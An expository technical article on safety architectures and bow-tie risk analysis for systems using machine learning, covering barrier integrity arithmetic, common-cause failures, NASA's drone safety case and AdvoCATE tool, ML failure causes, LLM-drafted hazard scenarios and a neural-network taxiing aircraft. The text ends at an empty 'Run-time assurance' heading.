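# Safety architectures for systems that use machine learning, in aviation and on the road

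## What a safety architecture contains

A safety architecture is a model of the ways a system could cause harm and of the measures that prevent or limit that harm. Safety engineers build one for a particular system in a particular use, such as a fleet of drones over farmland or a driverless car in city traffic. They record what could start an accident, what should stop it from developing, what could still limit the damage, and how bad the worst believable outcome would be. They commonly draw each part of the model as a bow-tie diagram. Aviation regulators already rely on this format to oversee risk, according to the SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025), a report from a European research project. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, uses the term "safety architecture" for the single model that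 joins all of a system's bow ties.

Machine learning makes such a model harder to fill in. No programmer can write rules that pick out every pedestrian in a camera image, so developers train a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, on labelled images until its outputs match the labels. Lives then depend on the network, but nobody has a complete list of the images it will get wrong. The engineer still has to place the network in the model and assign it a number.

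### A bow tie for a city street

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, drew a bow-tie diagram for a self-driving car in a simulated city. The example here follows theirs, with one barrier added. A neural network steers the car and sets its speed from camera images. The hazard, the condition or activity with the potential for harm, is driving through streets where people and other vehicles may be in the way. It is present on every trip, though on most trips nothing goes wrong. A threat is an event that could start an accident, here a pedestrian stepping into the lane. If the car responds too late, it reaches the top event, the point at which control over the hazard has been lost but no harm has occurred. In this example, the top event is the car closing on an obstruction at an unsafe speed. The consequence is the harmful event that can follow, here a collision.

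Barriers are the safety measures that interrupt this chain. A prevention barrier acts before the top event and a recovery barrier acts after it. The driving network is itself a prevention barrier, because it should slow the car for people in the road. The added prevention barrier is a pedestrian alarm, a separate detector that makes the car slow down when the network has not done so. The only recovery barrier is a radar brake. It calculates the car's stopping distance, compares that with the distance the forward radars measure, and overrides the network when there is too little room.

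| Threat | Prevention barriers | Top event | Recovery barrier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the lane | Driving network; pedestrian alarm | Car closes on an obstruction at an unsafe speed | Radar brake | Collision with the pedestrian |
| A slow or stopped vehicle blocks the lane | Driving network | Car closes on an obstruction at an unsafe speed | Radar brake | Collision with the vehicle |

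On paper the threats converge from the left on one top event and the consequences fan out to the right, hence the name.

Each barrier consists of controls, the specific devices, actions or procedures that implement it. The radar brake's controls are the radars, the stopping-distance calculation and the override. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) treats every barrier as a system that can have its own lower-level safety architecture. Engineers may also note escalation factors, the SafeTeam Consortium's term for reasons a control might fail or weaken. Mud on the camera lens is one, and a lens washer is a control against it.

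The integrity of a barrier is the probability that it does its safety job when needed. Denney and Pai tie this probability to a stated scenario and operating context, so an integrity of 0.99 for a clear afternoon gives no information about a wet night. Terms are used loosely enough in the field to cause mistakes. In the older paper, Denney and colleagues describe integrity as the likelihood of a dangerous breach, so readers have to check which meaning a number has before multiplying it. Denney and Pai also use "hazard" for the top event in the middle of the diagram, whereas the older paper uses it only for the surrounding situation, as in the street example.

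### Grading the risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. Engineers judge severity by the worst credible outcome, so on the street they would assume that a collision kills the pedestrian, even though many low-speed collisions cause only bruises. Initial risk is the risk before engineers account for the new barriers, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Denney and colleagues take existing safety measures into account when they set the initial risk, while Denney and Pai assume no mitigation. A large drop from initial to residual risk may therefore partly result from leaving existing measures out of the initial risk.

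A risk matrix grades an event's risk by its likelihood and severity. In the 5-by-5 version that Denney and Pai use, likelihood runs from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable), and severity from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic). Cell 1A is the worst and 5E the mildest. Barriers mostly make an event less likely. A collision that kills a pedestrian is equally severe whether it happens once per hundred trips or once per million. To lower the severity, an engineer has to change the outcome itself, for instance by capping the car's speed on streets with many pedestrians. Because the grid is coarse, an event's risk can double without moving it to another cell.

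Car engineers grade hazards somewhat differently. ISO 26262, the main international standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics, has four severity classes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists them as S0 for no injuries, S1 for light and moderate injuries, S2 for severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 for injuries where survival is uncertain. Instead of the likelihood of harm, engineers then rate exposure, which is how often the car is in the situation, and controllability, which is how easily someone could still avert the harm. The worst combination requires the strictest development grade, while many milder ones require only ordinary quality management.

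### The arithmetic of barriers

Suppose that a pedestrian steps in front of the car with probability 0.01 per trip. The driving network has an integrity of 0.9, the pedestrian alarm 0.99 and the radar brake 0.95. These are invented figures, chosen to keep the sums short. An event passes a barrier only when the barrier fails, so each integrity enters the sum as one minus itself:

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.00001

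That is the probability of the top event, one in 100,000 trips. The radar brake fails in 5% of those cases:

0.00001 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.0000005

The car hits a pedestrian on 5 trips in 10 million. When several threats lead to one top event, Hartsell and colleagues add their contributions. Denney and colleagues use the exact rule for probabilities, which also subtracts the cases in which two threats reach the top event at once. For two independent threats that each reach it on one trip in 100,000, the correction is a negligible one in 10 billion.

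Far more depends on the multiplication. It is valid only if each barrier's failures are independent of the others', and Hartsell and colleagues state this assumption next to their formula: no two barriers may share a failure mode. Now let the driving network and the pedestrian alarm take their images from one camera, so that whatever blinds the network also blinds the alarm. Once the network has failed, the alarm fails with certainty:

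0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.00005

The risk is now 5 trips in 100,000, a hundred times higher. The diagram still shows the alarm with a value of 0.99, but the alarm no longer reduces the risk. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate barriers at once.

An alarm that fails whenever the network fails must fail in at least one encounter in ten, so its integrity over those encounters cannot exceed 0.9. The printed figure of 0.99 must therefore have come from easier conditions, such as a test track in good light. If it had held in real encounters, the worst case would have been that all of the alarm's failures coincided with the network's, and the risk would have risen tenfold instead of a hundredfold. In either case, the engineer needs to know the alarm's integrity in situations where the network has already failed, and testing each barrier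 on its own does not provide that number.

Barriers can also fail together even when they share no parts. Suppose it rains heavily on a tenth of trips. The camera-based network fails in 5% of encounters in dry weather and 55% in heavy rain, or 10% overall. The radar brake fails in 2% of encounters in dry weather and 32% in heavy rain, or 5% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives a joint failure probability of 0.5%. Multiplying the rates separately for dry and rainy trips, then averaging the results by share of trips, gives 1.85%. This is nearly four times as high because heavy rain makes both barriers more likely to fail on the same trips.

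Hartsell and colleagues built their method around this sort of dependence. In their simulator, rain made the radar noisier, and the driving network's performance depended on image quality, so they made each barrier's integrity a function of the weather, known component faults and readings from onboard monitors. When the car is driving and the conditions are known, the calculation captures the shared effect of rain. At the design stage, when only the probabilities of different weather are known, their formula averages the prevention barriers and the recovery barrier separately, which again leaves out this shared effect. The car's driving network and emergency brake also depend on a shared component. The network uses cameras and the brake uses radar, but the commands of both pass through one component that sets speed and steering, and a fault there could disable them together.

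The quality of the integrity figures limits the quality of every risk estimate calculated from them. For one barrier, the driving network's response to a slow or stopped vehicle ahead, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenes in which that threat was the only one present. They then applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the failure probability from *k* failures in *n* trials as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Under this rule, even no failures in 300 scenes would give an integrity of only about 0.997. Claiming 0.9999 would take thousands of trials or some other kind of argument. Across 600 simulated runs, their risk estimates correlated strongly with the collisions that followed. This is encouraging, but crashes were common in the simulator and are rare on real roads. Hartsell and colleagues point out that unbiased random sampling would then seldom turn up the combinations of conditions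 that matter.

### Neighbouring documents

A safety architecture describes possible accidents, and a system architecture describes the machine: the camera, the computers, the radars, the brakes and the connections between them. Engineers need to compare the two. For example, two barriers in a bow tie may take their images from the same camera, which engineers can see in a wiring plan but not in the bow tie. The bow tie can also inform the system architecture. If everything in it depends on one camera, engineers have a good reason to install a radar. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found that the aviation literature offers practitioners relatively little help with this, particularly on how the choice of system architecture affects the safety requirements for each part.

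A bow tie combines two older kinds of diagram, the fault tree and the event tree. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. An event tree starts from the unwanted event and branches forwards according to whether each later measure works or fails. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security*, a 2021 survey of modelling methods, describes a bow tie with the fault tree on the left and the event tree on the right. A barrier enters the fault tree through an AND, so the trouble spreads only if the initial failure occurs and the barrier also fails.

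Fault trees are good for exposing shared causes. Analysts search them for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the unwanted event. In the street example with separate cameras, the smallest combination is a pedestrian in the lane, a failed network and a failed alarm. If the network and the alarm share one camera, a pedestrian and a blinded camera are enough. The engineer can see from this shorter combination where the factor of a hundred came from.

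The hazard log is a running list of known hazards, with the causes of each, the measures against it and the status of the work on it. Analysts use the log to choose which hazards need a bow tie diagram, and they add any threat they discover while drawing one or while the system is in service.

All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US aviation regulator required one before it would let Denney and colleagues' drones fly out of their pilots' sight. Denney and colleagues list its minimum contents: a description of the system and its surroundings, the intended changes, the aircraft's capabilities and airworthiness, the hazard and risk analyses, and the plans for continuing to manage risk. In Denney and Pai's later scheme, the safety case includes the safety architecture, logs of hazards, requirements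 and evidence, and a written rationale. The rationale can follow the bow tie from right to left. Collisions are rare enough if the top event is rare enough and the radar brake works. The top event is rare enough if pedestrians step out no more often than assumed and the prevention barriers work. Each branch has to end in evidence, such as test results or traffic counts, because otherwise the 0.9 and the 0.99 are unsupported.

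### What machine learning adds

Safety engineering developed around parts that wear out or fail at random, such as a relay that sticks, and programming errors that a reviewer may find in the code. A trained network with fixed parameters fits neither description. It always returns the same answer for the same image. One difficulty of machine learning that the SafeTeam Consortium lists is that some systems respond differently to inputs that appear identical. However, two camera frames that look alike to a person may differ in thousands of pixel values, and those differences can change the answer. A fixed network is wrong on certain images every time. Nobody can list those images in advance, because there are far too many possible images to check and no person wrote the rule that separates right answers from wrong ones. For reasons like these, a SafeTeam workshop in September 2024 judged bow-tie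 diagrams unsuitable for higher levels of automation, a judgment that is also relevant to event chains in general.

If the network contains no chance, an integrity of 0.9 has to get its chance from the street. It is the probability that the next encounter produces an image that the network handles correctly. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, puts this as a contract. Let *A* be the assumptions about where and how the system operates, and *G* the guarantee that its output must meet. Ideally, every input that satisfies *A* leads to an output that satisfies *G*. No realistic model achieves that, so the working requirement is a probability:

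P(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable share of correct behaviour, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use.

The assumptions in *A* include the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as place, speed, light and weather. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off driving feature for divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. Every integrity in a bow tie holds only for the specified domain. But an operational design domain covers more than the training data does. A man in a carnival costume on a sunny afternoon is within the permitted conditions, yet a network whose training data included nothing like him may fail to detect him. Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution.

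Nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs on a real street, so developers estimate the failure rate by counting failures on a test set. The estimate therefore depends on the mix of conditions in that set. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in good conditions and 40% on wet evenings. If wet evenings make up 5% of real encounters, it misses about 2.1% overall. If they make up only 0.5% of the test images, the measured figure is 0.3%, and the engineer enters an integrity of 0.997 in the bow tie instead of 0.979. The result will then be wrong by a factor of seven, even if the rest of the arithmetic is correct.

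This can all happen without any part failing. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed what happens if the hands-off driving feature's perception software wrongly concludes that the road meets the required conditions. The feature switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel, even though the car still needs the driver to steer. They found that this event required only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, a companion standard on hazards that arise while everything works as built, the same event counted as a hazard that could cause severe injury, and the remaining risk had to be assessed further.

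### From a gap in the data to a collision

Burton explains such failures with a causal chain that he adapts from older work on dependable computers. A cause during development leaves the model with a latent weakness, called an insufficiency. In service, an input called the triggering condition exposes the weakness, and the model makes an error. If later processing does not catch the error, the system acts unsafely and violates a safety goal, such as avoiding collisions with pedestrians.

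Safety problems can begin with an incomplete specification. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify from what distance, how much of the person a parked van may hide, or how many wrong answers in a row the car can tolerate. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) attributes such omissions to a gap between what people intend and what they manage to write down, and adds that a specification can also go out of date as the surroundings change. If nobody thinks about people in wheelchairs, nobody will collect images of them or test for them, and the detector may pass every test but fail to detect a wheelchair user on the road.

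The data may be unrepresentative even when the specification is good. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which the training images contain too few scenes with poor visibility or small pedestrians. The detector does well on average but violates its safety requirement when a child crosses at dusk.

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) distinguishes two forms of labelling error. In the first, people in the images are unlabelled or marked as irrelevant, so the model never learns to detect them. In the second, the label names the wrong class, so the model learns a false association. Developers usually label the test images in the same way, so a detector that misses the half-hidden cyclists the annotators ignored will still score well.

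Some models are also so sensitive that sensor noise, a few raindrops or a slight shift in brightness turns a correct answer into a wrong one, although a person would hardly notice the difference. An attacker can look for such changes. Finally, performance can drop on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data the model was trained on. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that developers should treat this drop as a safety problem in its own right, whereas machine-learning researchers have tended to see it only as a limit on performance.

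A single wrong answer seldom causes a crash, because a car's camera delivers many images per second and software that tracks objects over time can bridge one miss. Runs of consecutive errors are harder to filter out than scattered ones, so Burton asks how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Because the model is fixed and successive images of the same person in the same light are nearly identical, a network that misses her once is likely to keep missing her. The chance of ten consecutive misses is therefore far higher than the one in 10 billion that would follow if each miss had an independent 10% chance.

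Developers can break the chain during development, by keeping the weakness out of the model, or in operation, through measures that stop an error from becoming an unsafe action. The table draws mainly on Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, with a row on labels added.

| Origin of the error | Measure in development | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | Refine the requirement; check the training set against a description of the operational design domain | Compare with other sensors to find missed pedestrians |
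| Unrepresentative data | Balance the training set, for example with more children and more poor light | Check whether detections are plausible; brake earlier when confidence is low |
| Labelling errors | Have a second annotator relabel a sample, including test images | Compare with other sensors |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Train on deliberately disturbed images | Certify how large a disturbance an answer can withstand |
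| Out-of-distribution input | None in Burton's analysis | Detect unfamiliar inputs and discard the model's output |

In bow-tie terms, work during development raises the integrity of the driving network as a barrier. The measures in operation are further controls, and their effect is calculated in the same way. Burton rates them by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous errors that they catch. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians and a comparison with radar data catches 90% of those misses, 1% of all pedestrians remain undetected and the combined integrity is 0.99. This holds only if engineers measured the 90% on pedestrians the detector had missed. The radar's average performance would be the wrong figure to use, for the same reason that the pedestrian alarm failed.

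Missed pedestrians are harder to catch afterwards than false detections, because a miss leaves nothing for software to check. Software can check a false detection, for instance by testing whether a person could have moved that fast. Burton concludes that developers may do better to tune a model towards fewer misses and accept some scattered false alarms. However, a car that brakes hard when no pedestrian is there endangers the driver behind, which adds a new threat to the bow tie, with its own top event and barriers.

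Burton expects that for many applications, no combination of these measures will support a convincing safety argument for the system as it stands. Developers then have to reduce the demands on the model. They can make the car drive more slowly in certain weather or exclude some situations from the operational design domain, and the rest of the system has to keep the car within the new limits.

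## NASA's drone flights: joining bow ties into one safety architecture

The method of joining bow ties into one model comes from flight trials that involved no machine learning. NASA was developing an air traffic management system for small drones. To test it, NASA had to fly several drones at once, some beyond their pilots' sight, which required approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Denney and colleagues wrote the safety case, and the FAA approved the flights based on it. The barriers were radars, human observers, radio calls and crew procedures. Denney and Pai later applied the same method to an aircraft steered by a neural network.

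The drones flew at up to 700 feet inside a fixed block of airspace, the operating range, over thinly populated land in California's Central Valley. *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (Denney, 2024) gives the site as Crows Landing Airfield. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2017) mentions buildings, power lines, railways and road traffic on the ground, and a few small airports nearby. Farm aircraft fly low there, and some of their known routes crossed the operating range. Other light aircraft might have no working transponder, the device that answers air traffic control's radar. Controllers cannot see an aircraft without one at low altitude, so the drone crews needed their own ground radar and observers.

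As far as Denney and colleagues know, this was the first US approval for several small drones to fly beyond their pilots' sight over populated land, in airspace shared with other aircraft. The qualifiers matter because *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2017) lists an earlier approved safety case for a NASA research drone that flew off the Alaskan coast in 2013, partly in national airspace.

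A safety architecture is also specific to one operation. Clothier and colleagues compare the Californian flights with a gas company's pipeline inspections in Queensland. In both, a drone could hit an aircraft or fall on someone. The Queensland drone was heavier and flew higher, so a fall was more likely to kill, but it passed over fewer people and met less air traffic. It also covered too large an area for ground radar, one of the main barriers in California, to be practical.

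### One event in several diagrams

Denney and colleagues illustrate their method with two hazards from the safety case. H1 is drones flying beyond sight inside the operating range. H2 is aircraft without working transponders circling to land or take off at an airfield just outside the range. Engineers could treat H2 as a special case of H1, but H2 leaves the crew less time to react because an aircraft that turns the wrong way is already close. A drone that strays out of the range could also fly into the circling traffic.

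In H1, a crewed aircraft enters the operating range (the intrusion), comes too close to a drone (the loss of safe separation), and collides with it. Denney and colleagues drew one bow tie around the intrusion and another around the loss of separation, so the same event has a different role in each.

| Event | Bow tie centred on the intrusion | Bow tie centred on the loss of separation |
|---|---|---|
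| Aircraft enters the operating range | Top event | Threat |
| Loss of safe separation | Consequence | Top event |
| Midair collision | Not shown | Consequence |

Both diagrams contain the same three barriers between the intrusion and the loss of separation: avoidance manoeuvres, an independent mechanism for aborting the flight, and emergency procedures. Engineers usually draw each bow tie separately. If someone lowers the integrity of the avoidance manoeuvres in only one diagram, the safety case contains two different risks for the same part of the accident sequence. The crew's written procedures and the equipment must also match the diagrams. Denney and colleagues warn that keeping them all consistent can become as critical to safety as the hazards, and they cite the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

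Events are easy to mislabel. Denney and colleagues describe their own intrusion diagram by calling event E5 a threat in one sentence and a consequence in the next.

Separate diagrams can also understate the total risk. A third bow tie, for H2, again has the intrusion as its top event. Some of its threats, such as a drone crew that has lost track of the surrounding traffic, also appear in the H1 diagram, while others apply only to H2. An engineer who estimates the likelihood of an intrusion from either diagram alone therefore underestimates it.

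### From a shared list to a graph

The solution is to store the information once and generate the diagrams from it. Denney and colleagues build the model in three steps.

They begin with the safety signature, a shared list of every event, barrier and control in the operation:

Σ = (*E*, *B*, *C*)

*E* is the set of events, *B* the set of barriers and *C* the set of controls. Each control belongs to a barrier and has an integrity and the name of whoever is responsible for it, such as the pilot in command. The intrusion appears once in *E*, no matter how many diagrams use it.

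Next, they connect these elements in a graph for each hazard, which they call a controlled event structure. Its nodes are events and controls from the signature, with the controls grouped into barriers, and its arrows run from cause to effect. Part of the graph for H1 looks like this, with barriers in square brackets:

intrusion → [avoidance manoeuvres] → [flight abort] → [emergency procedures] → loss of separation → [piloting actions] → midair collision

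The graph must be directed and acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Otherwise an event could be among its own causes, and a calculation running from causes to effects would never finish. A graph containing the slip over E5 would fail this test, because an event that is both a threat and a consequence of the intrusion creates a loop.

The safety architecture is then the signature, the set of hazards *H*, and one graph *G* for each hazard *h*, all consistent with one another:

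*SA* = (Σ, *H*, {*G*ₕ : *h* in *H*})

Events in the graph become threats, top events or consequences only when an engineer picks an event to look at. To draw the bow tie for the loss of separation, the software starts at that event and follows the arrows backwards past the barriers to the nearest earlier events, and forwards in the same way to the nearest later ones. If the engineer picks the intrusion instead, the bow tie shifts one event to the left. Each bow tie is thus a view of the graph, and editing one view changes the graph and every other view of it.

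NASA's software for this is AdvoCATE (Assurance Case Automation Toolset). It also automates changes that would be tedious to make by hand across many diagrams. For example, an early draft had separate barriers for notifying air traffic control and for broadcasting a warning on the local radio frequency, and the engineers later merged them into the emergency procedures. They can also split an event, such as the loss of safe separation, into a loss of the normal safe distance followed by a near collision, which gives the crew two points at which to react.

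### Carrying risk through the graph

AdvoCATE calculates likelihood from left to right, with the same multiplication as in the street example. Denney, Pai and Johnson, in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, derive the rule for one path from a threat with probability *P*(*t*) through barriers with integrities *I*₁ to *I*ₘ:

*P*(path) = *P*(*t*) × (1 − *I*₁) × … × (1 − *I*ₘ)

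Besides independence, Denney's slides list the cautious assumption that the top event is certain if a threat occurs and no barrier works. Severity is worked out in the opposite direction, from right to left, so each earlier event gets the severity of the worst consequence it can lead to.

When several paths lead to one event, AdvoCATE needs the probability that at least one of them occurs. For two paths, the inclusion-exclusion principle gives:

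*P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*)

With three paths, the rule is to add the single probabilities, subtract those of the pairs, and add back that of all three together.

Suppose that on a day of flying, the drone crew loses track of the traffic with probability 0.1, and an aircraft leaves the airfield's traffic pattern towards the drones with probability 0.2. Both figures are invented. Assume too that a single radar barrier with an integrity of 0.99 stands between each threat and an intrusion. The paths have probabilities of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. Both occur if both threats arise and the radar fails, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The probability of an intrusion is therefore:

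0.001 + 0.002 − 0.0002 = 0.0028

If the H1 diagram contained only the crew's lapse, an engineer would read 0.001 from it, about a third of the correct figure. If the H2 diagram contained both threats, adding the two diagrams' totals would give 0.0038, which counts the lapse twice. The shared signature prevents both mistakes by identifying the lapse in the two diagrams as one event.

The calculation continues to the right. Denney, Pai and Johnson published integrities for the barriers in the NASA safety case: 0.99 for ground-based surveillance, 0.99 for avoidance manoeuvres, 0.999 for the flight abort, 0.5 for emergency procedures and 0.9 for the pilots' own actions. Placed in the simplified chain above, they give:

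Loss of separation: 0.0028 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000000014

Midair collision: 0.000000014 × 0.1 = 0.0000000014

That is 1.4 collisions per billion days of flying, which is suspiciously low. The integrities are estimates to the nearest power of ten. Denney, Pai and Johnson based them on operating data, simulations and manufacturers' specifications where they could, and on cautious assumptions elsewhere.

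The weaker point is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. In this example, an intrusion happens only when the radar has failed, so the crew may not know there is an aircraft to avoid. If they therefore neither manoeuvre nor abort, those two barriers contribute nothing, and the probability of a collision rises to 0.0028 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00014, a hundred thousand times higher. Clothier and colleagues recognise the problem, and the original low figure depends on their separate written argument that surveillance and avoidance fail independently. They base that argument partly on differences in how the two work and what data they use, and partly on the management of common causes.

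Denney, Pai and Johnson still prefer calculating risk to using the points system in the first version of SORA, an international guide to drone risk. Under that system, an operation might start in ground-risk class 7, and two measures worth −2 and −1 would bring it down to class 4. They object that the classes are only ranks. Nothing in the guide establishes that each step down represents the same reduction in risk, so subtracting points can give false assurance. The guide's defenders reply that data are scarce and hard to collect. The objection is sound, but wrongly assuming that events are independent can distort a calculated risk just as badly. Denney, Pai and Johnson propose Bayesian networks, which are graphs of conditional probabilities, partly so that engineers can represent such dependencies.

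### Automatic checks

AdvoCATE searches the graph for several kinds of mistake, including an event chain with no barrier or control between two events. When Denney and colleagues split the loss of separation in two, the software warned them that there was no barrier or control between the new events. The warning was correct, since the drones would have needed something like an automatic collision-avoidance system and the model did not include one.

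Another check is whether the same control appears twice on one path, for instance to prevent a top event and then to recover from it. If a radar with an integrity of 0.99 is used for both, the formula multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and gives a one-in-10,000 chance that it fails both times. But a radar that was broken before the intrusion is probably still broken a minute later, so the true chance is close to one in 100.

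The software also flags paths that bypass a barrier. This happens when a path uses different controls of one barrier at different points, and a failure at the first point makes the later controls useless. Using a barrier twice can be legitimate. In the separation diagram, the pilots' safety actions come both before and after the top event, with different controls each time. But a pilot too overloaded to act before the loss of separation may still be unable to act after it, so the engineer has to decide whether to give the second use any credit.

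All three checks work on the structure of the graph and the names in it. If two controls have different names but run on the same power supply, neither the repeated-control check nor the bypass check will find the connection. Someone has to trace it in the system architecture and enter it in the model.

### Views for regulators and crew

The FAA wanted to see how the barriers worked together and how far they reduced the risk. It wanted to see detailed controls only for particular barriers, such as the radar. Denney and colleagues therefore used a view that shows the barriers in each scenario and hides the controls. The view also let them assess the risk quickly.

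Clothier and colleagues report that diagrams of the barriers did not satisfy the FAA on their own, and that it asked for further assurance that the critical barriers were fit for their purpose. The safety case provided this through structured arguments linking each claim to evidence. Denney and Pai's 2017 slides outline the argument for surveillance, which covers how the crew would detect aircraft in the radar's cone of silence (the blind region above the antenna), whether the display gave an adequate picture, and who checked the display before flight. Clothier and colleagues found such arguments most useful where a scenario depended on a single barrier, or where the calculation assumed an independence that needed justifying.

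The crew view is a table for the people running the flights. It lists the barriers that each role, such as mission manager or pilot in command, must operate against each threat, and engineers can use it to write checklists. Another view shows the person responsible for a barrier its controls, the threats it handles and what may follow if it fails. A third view gathers everything connected to one event, so an analyst studying the intrusion sees the threats and consequences from H1 and H2 together.

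Formally, each view has a starting element, a list of the kinds of node and link to display, and a query that retrieves each kind from the architecture. The software generates the views, so the pilot's table and the regulator's diagram use the same version of the model.

### Hazards that nobody listed

If Denney and colleagues had not thought of the farm aircraft, their graph could still have passed every check. Each chain would have had its barriers, the views would have agreed, and the calculated risk would have had no term for that aircraft. The central claim of the structured argument in Denney and Pai's 2017 slides is that the measures adequately control all *identified* hazards, and it rests on a stated assumption that hazard identification is complete and correct. Because the assumption is written down, a regulator knows to question it, but the software cannot test it.

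AdvoCATE helps engineers search more widely for hazards. NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022) describes functions for listing what each part of a system should do and how it might deviate, and for entering an existing barrier as the source of a new hazard. For example, aborting a drone's flight may protect an aircraft but drop the drone on a road. Engineers still have to think of the hazards themselves, and monitoring the system in service can reveal what they overlooked.

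Language models can also give analysts ideas for hazard scenarios. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) presents HaGen, a tool that drafts scenarios in the style of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a crew declaring an emergency. The model then generates a set of contributing factors, such as weather, flight phase and human error, and a short account of how they combined. HaGen also links each scenario to the most similar real reports, so that the analyst can check it against actual events.

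Mascia and colleagues tested three small language models, each with and without extra training on past reports, and with either no examples or three examples in the prompt. They requested 200 scenarios across ten outcomes from each of the 12 set-ups. They counted a scenario as invalid if it broke the required format, used a disallowed value or had the wrong outcome. The share of invalid scenarios ranged from 4%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no extra training and no examples, to 98%, for a Ministral model with the extra training. Much stronger models existed by 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to what language models can do.

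Mascia and colleagues judged realism by comparing each scenario's factors with those in 1,993 held-back reports. They chose the Llama set-up with three examples for further work, although 13% of its scenarios were invalid, because its valid ones resembled real incidents more closely. On average, a scenario and its nearest real report shared 46% of their combined factors, compared with 20% without the examples. The 46% figure was statistically indistinguishable from the results of older search algorithms, which produce the factors but no narrative. In a second version, HaGen+, one of those algorithms chooses the factors and the language model only writes the narrative. This change eliminated the invalid scenarios.

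This scoring method limits what the experiment can establish about missing hazards. A scenario scores well if it resembles something already reported, so a correct warning about an unprecedented accident would score badly. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their measure to judge plausibility beyond known events. They use "novel" to mean a plausible combination of factors that nobody has listed before, and they do not claim to find unknown kinds of failure. New combinations are still useful, since an analyst may know about icing, night flying and radio confusion without having considered all three together.

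To keep HaGen's prompts short, Mascia and colleagues left out the report fields that describe a second aircraft. This is a gap for a case like NASA's drones, because H1 and H2 both concern encounters with a second aircraft. They present HaGen as an assistant to qualified analysts, who must review each draft, grade its severity and decide whether it belongs in the hazard log.

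## A taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network: updating risk from operation

In the NASA drone case, engineers estimated the integrity of each barrier before the flights. Denney and Pai later worked out how such estimates should change once a system is in service. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position. The accident to avoid is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side.

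### From camera to steering

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the system as an experimental Boeing design built around a network named TaxiNet. A camera on the wing films the runway ahead. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error (the sideways distance between the aircraft and the painted centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's). *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) reports that the network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. A conventional controller then turns the two estimates into steering commands using a fixed formula. The aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline, a limit based on the advice of professional pilots.

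If the network's estimate is wrong, even a controller that works correctly will steer the aircraft in the wrong direction. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for such cases in a flight simulator. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network on the results eliminated several of the failures.

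Denney and Pai drew their bow tie for an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without a crosswind. Other operating contexts have their own bow ties, joined in a graph like the one for the drones.

| Place in the bow tie | Element | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Controller malfunction | The controller steers away from the centreline for no reason |
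| Threat | Obscured markings | The network has no clear line from which to estimate position |
| Prevention barrier | Run-time monitoring | A monitor detects unsafe behaviour during taxiing |
| Prevention barrier | Controller failover | A backup replaces the faulty controller |
| Prevention barrier | Redundancy | Duplicate equipment keeps a function going after a failure |
| Prevention barrier | Perception failover | The system disengages the network when the aircraft deviates too far or for too long |
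| Top event | Offset violation | The aircraft exceeds the permitted distance from the centreline |
| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking | The aircraft stops before it reaches the edge |
| Consequence | Lateral runway overrun | The aircraft leaves the side of the runway |

The two threats are examples from a longer list. Without the barriers, the overrun is in cell 4A of the risk matrix, which means it is frequent but fairly low in severity. The barriers move it to 4D, which has the same severity but the second-lowest frequency.

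### Run-time assurance

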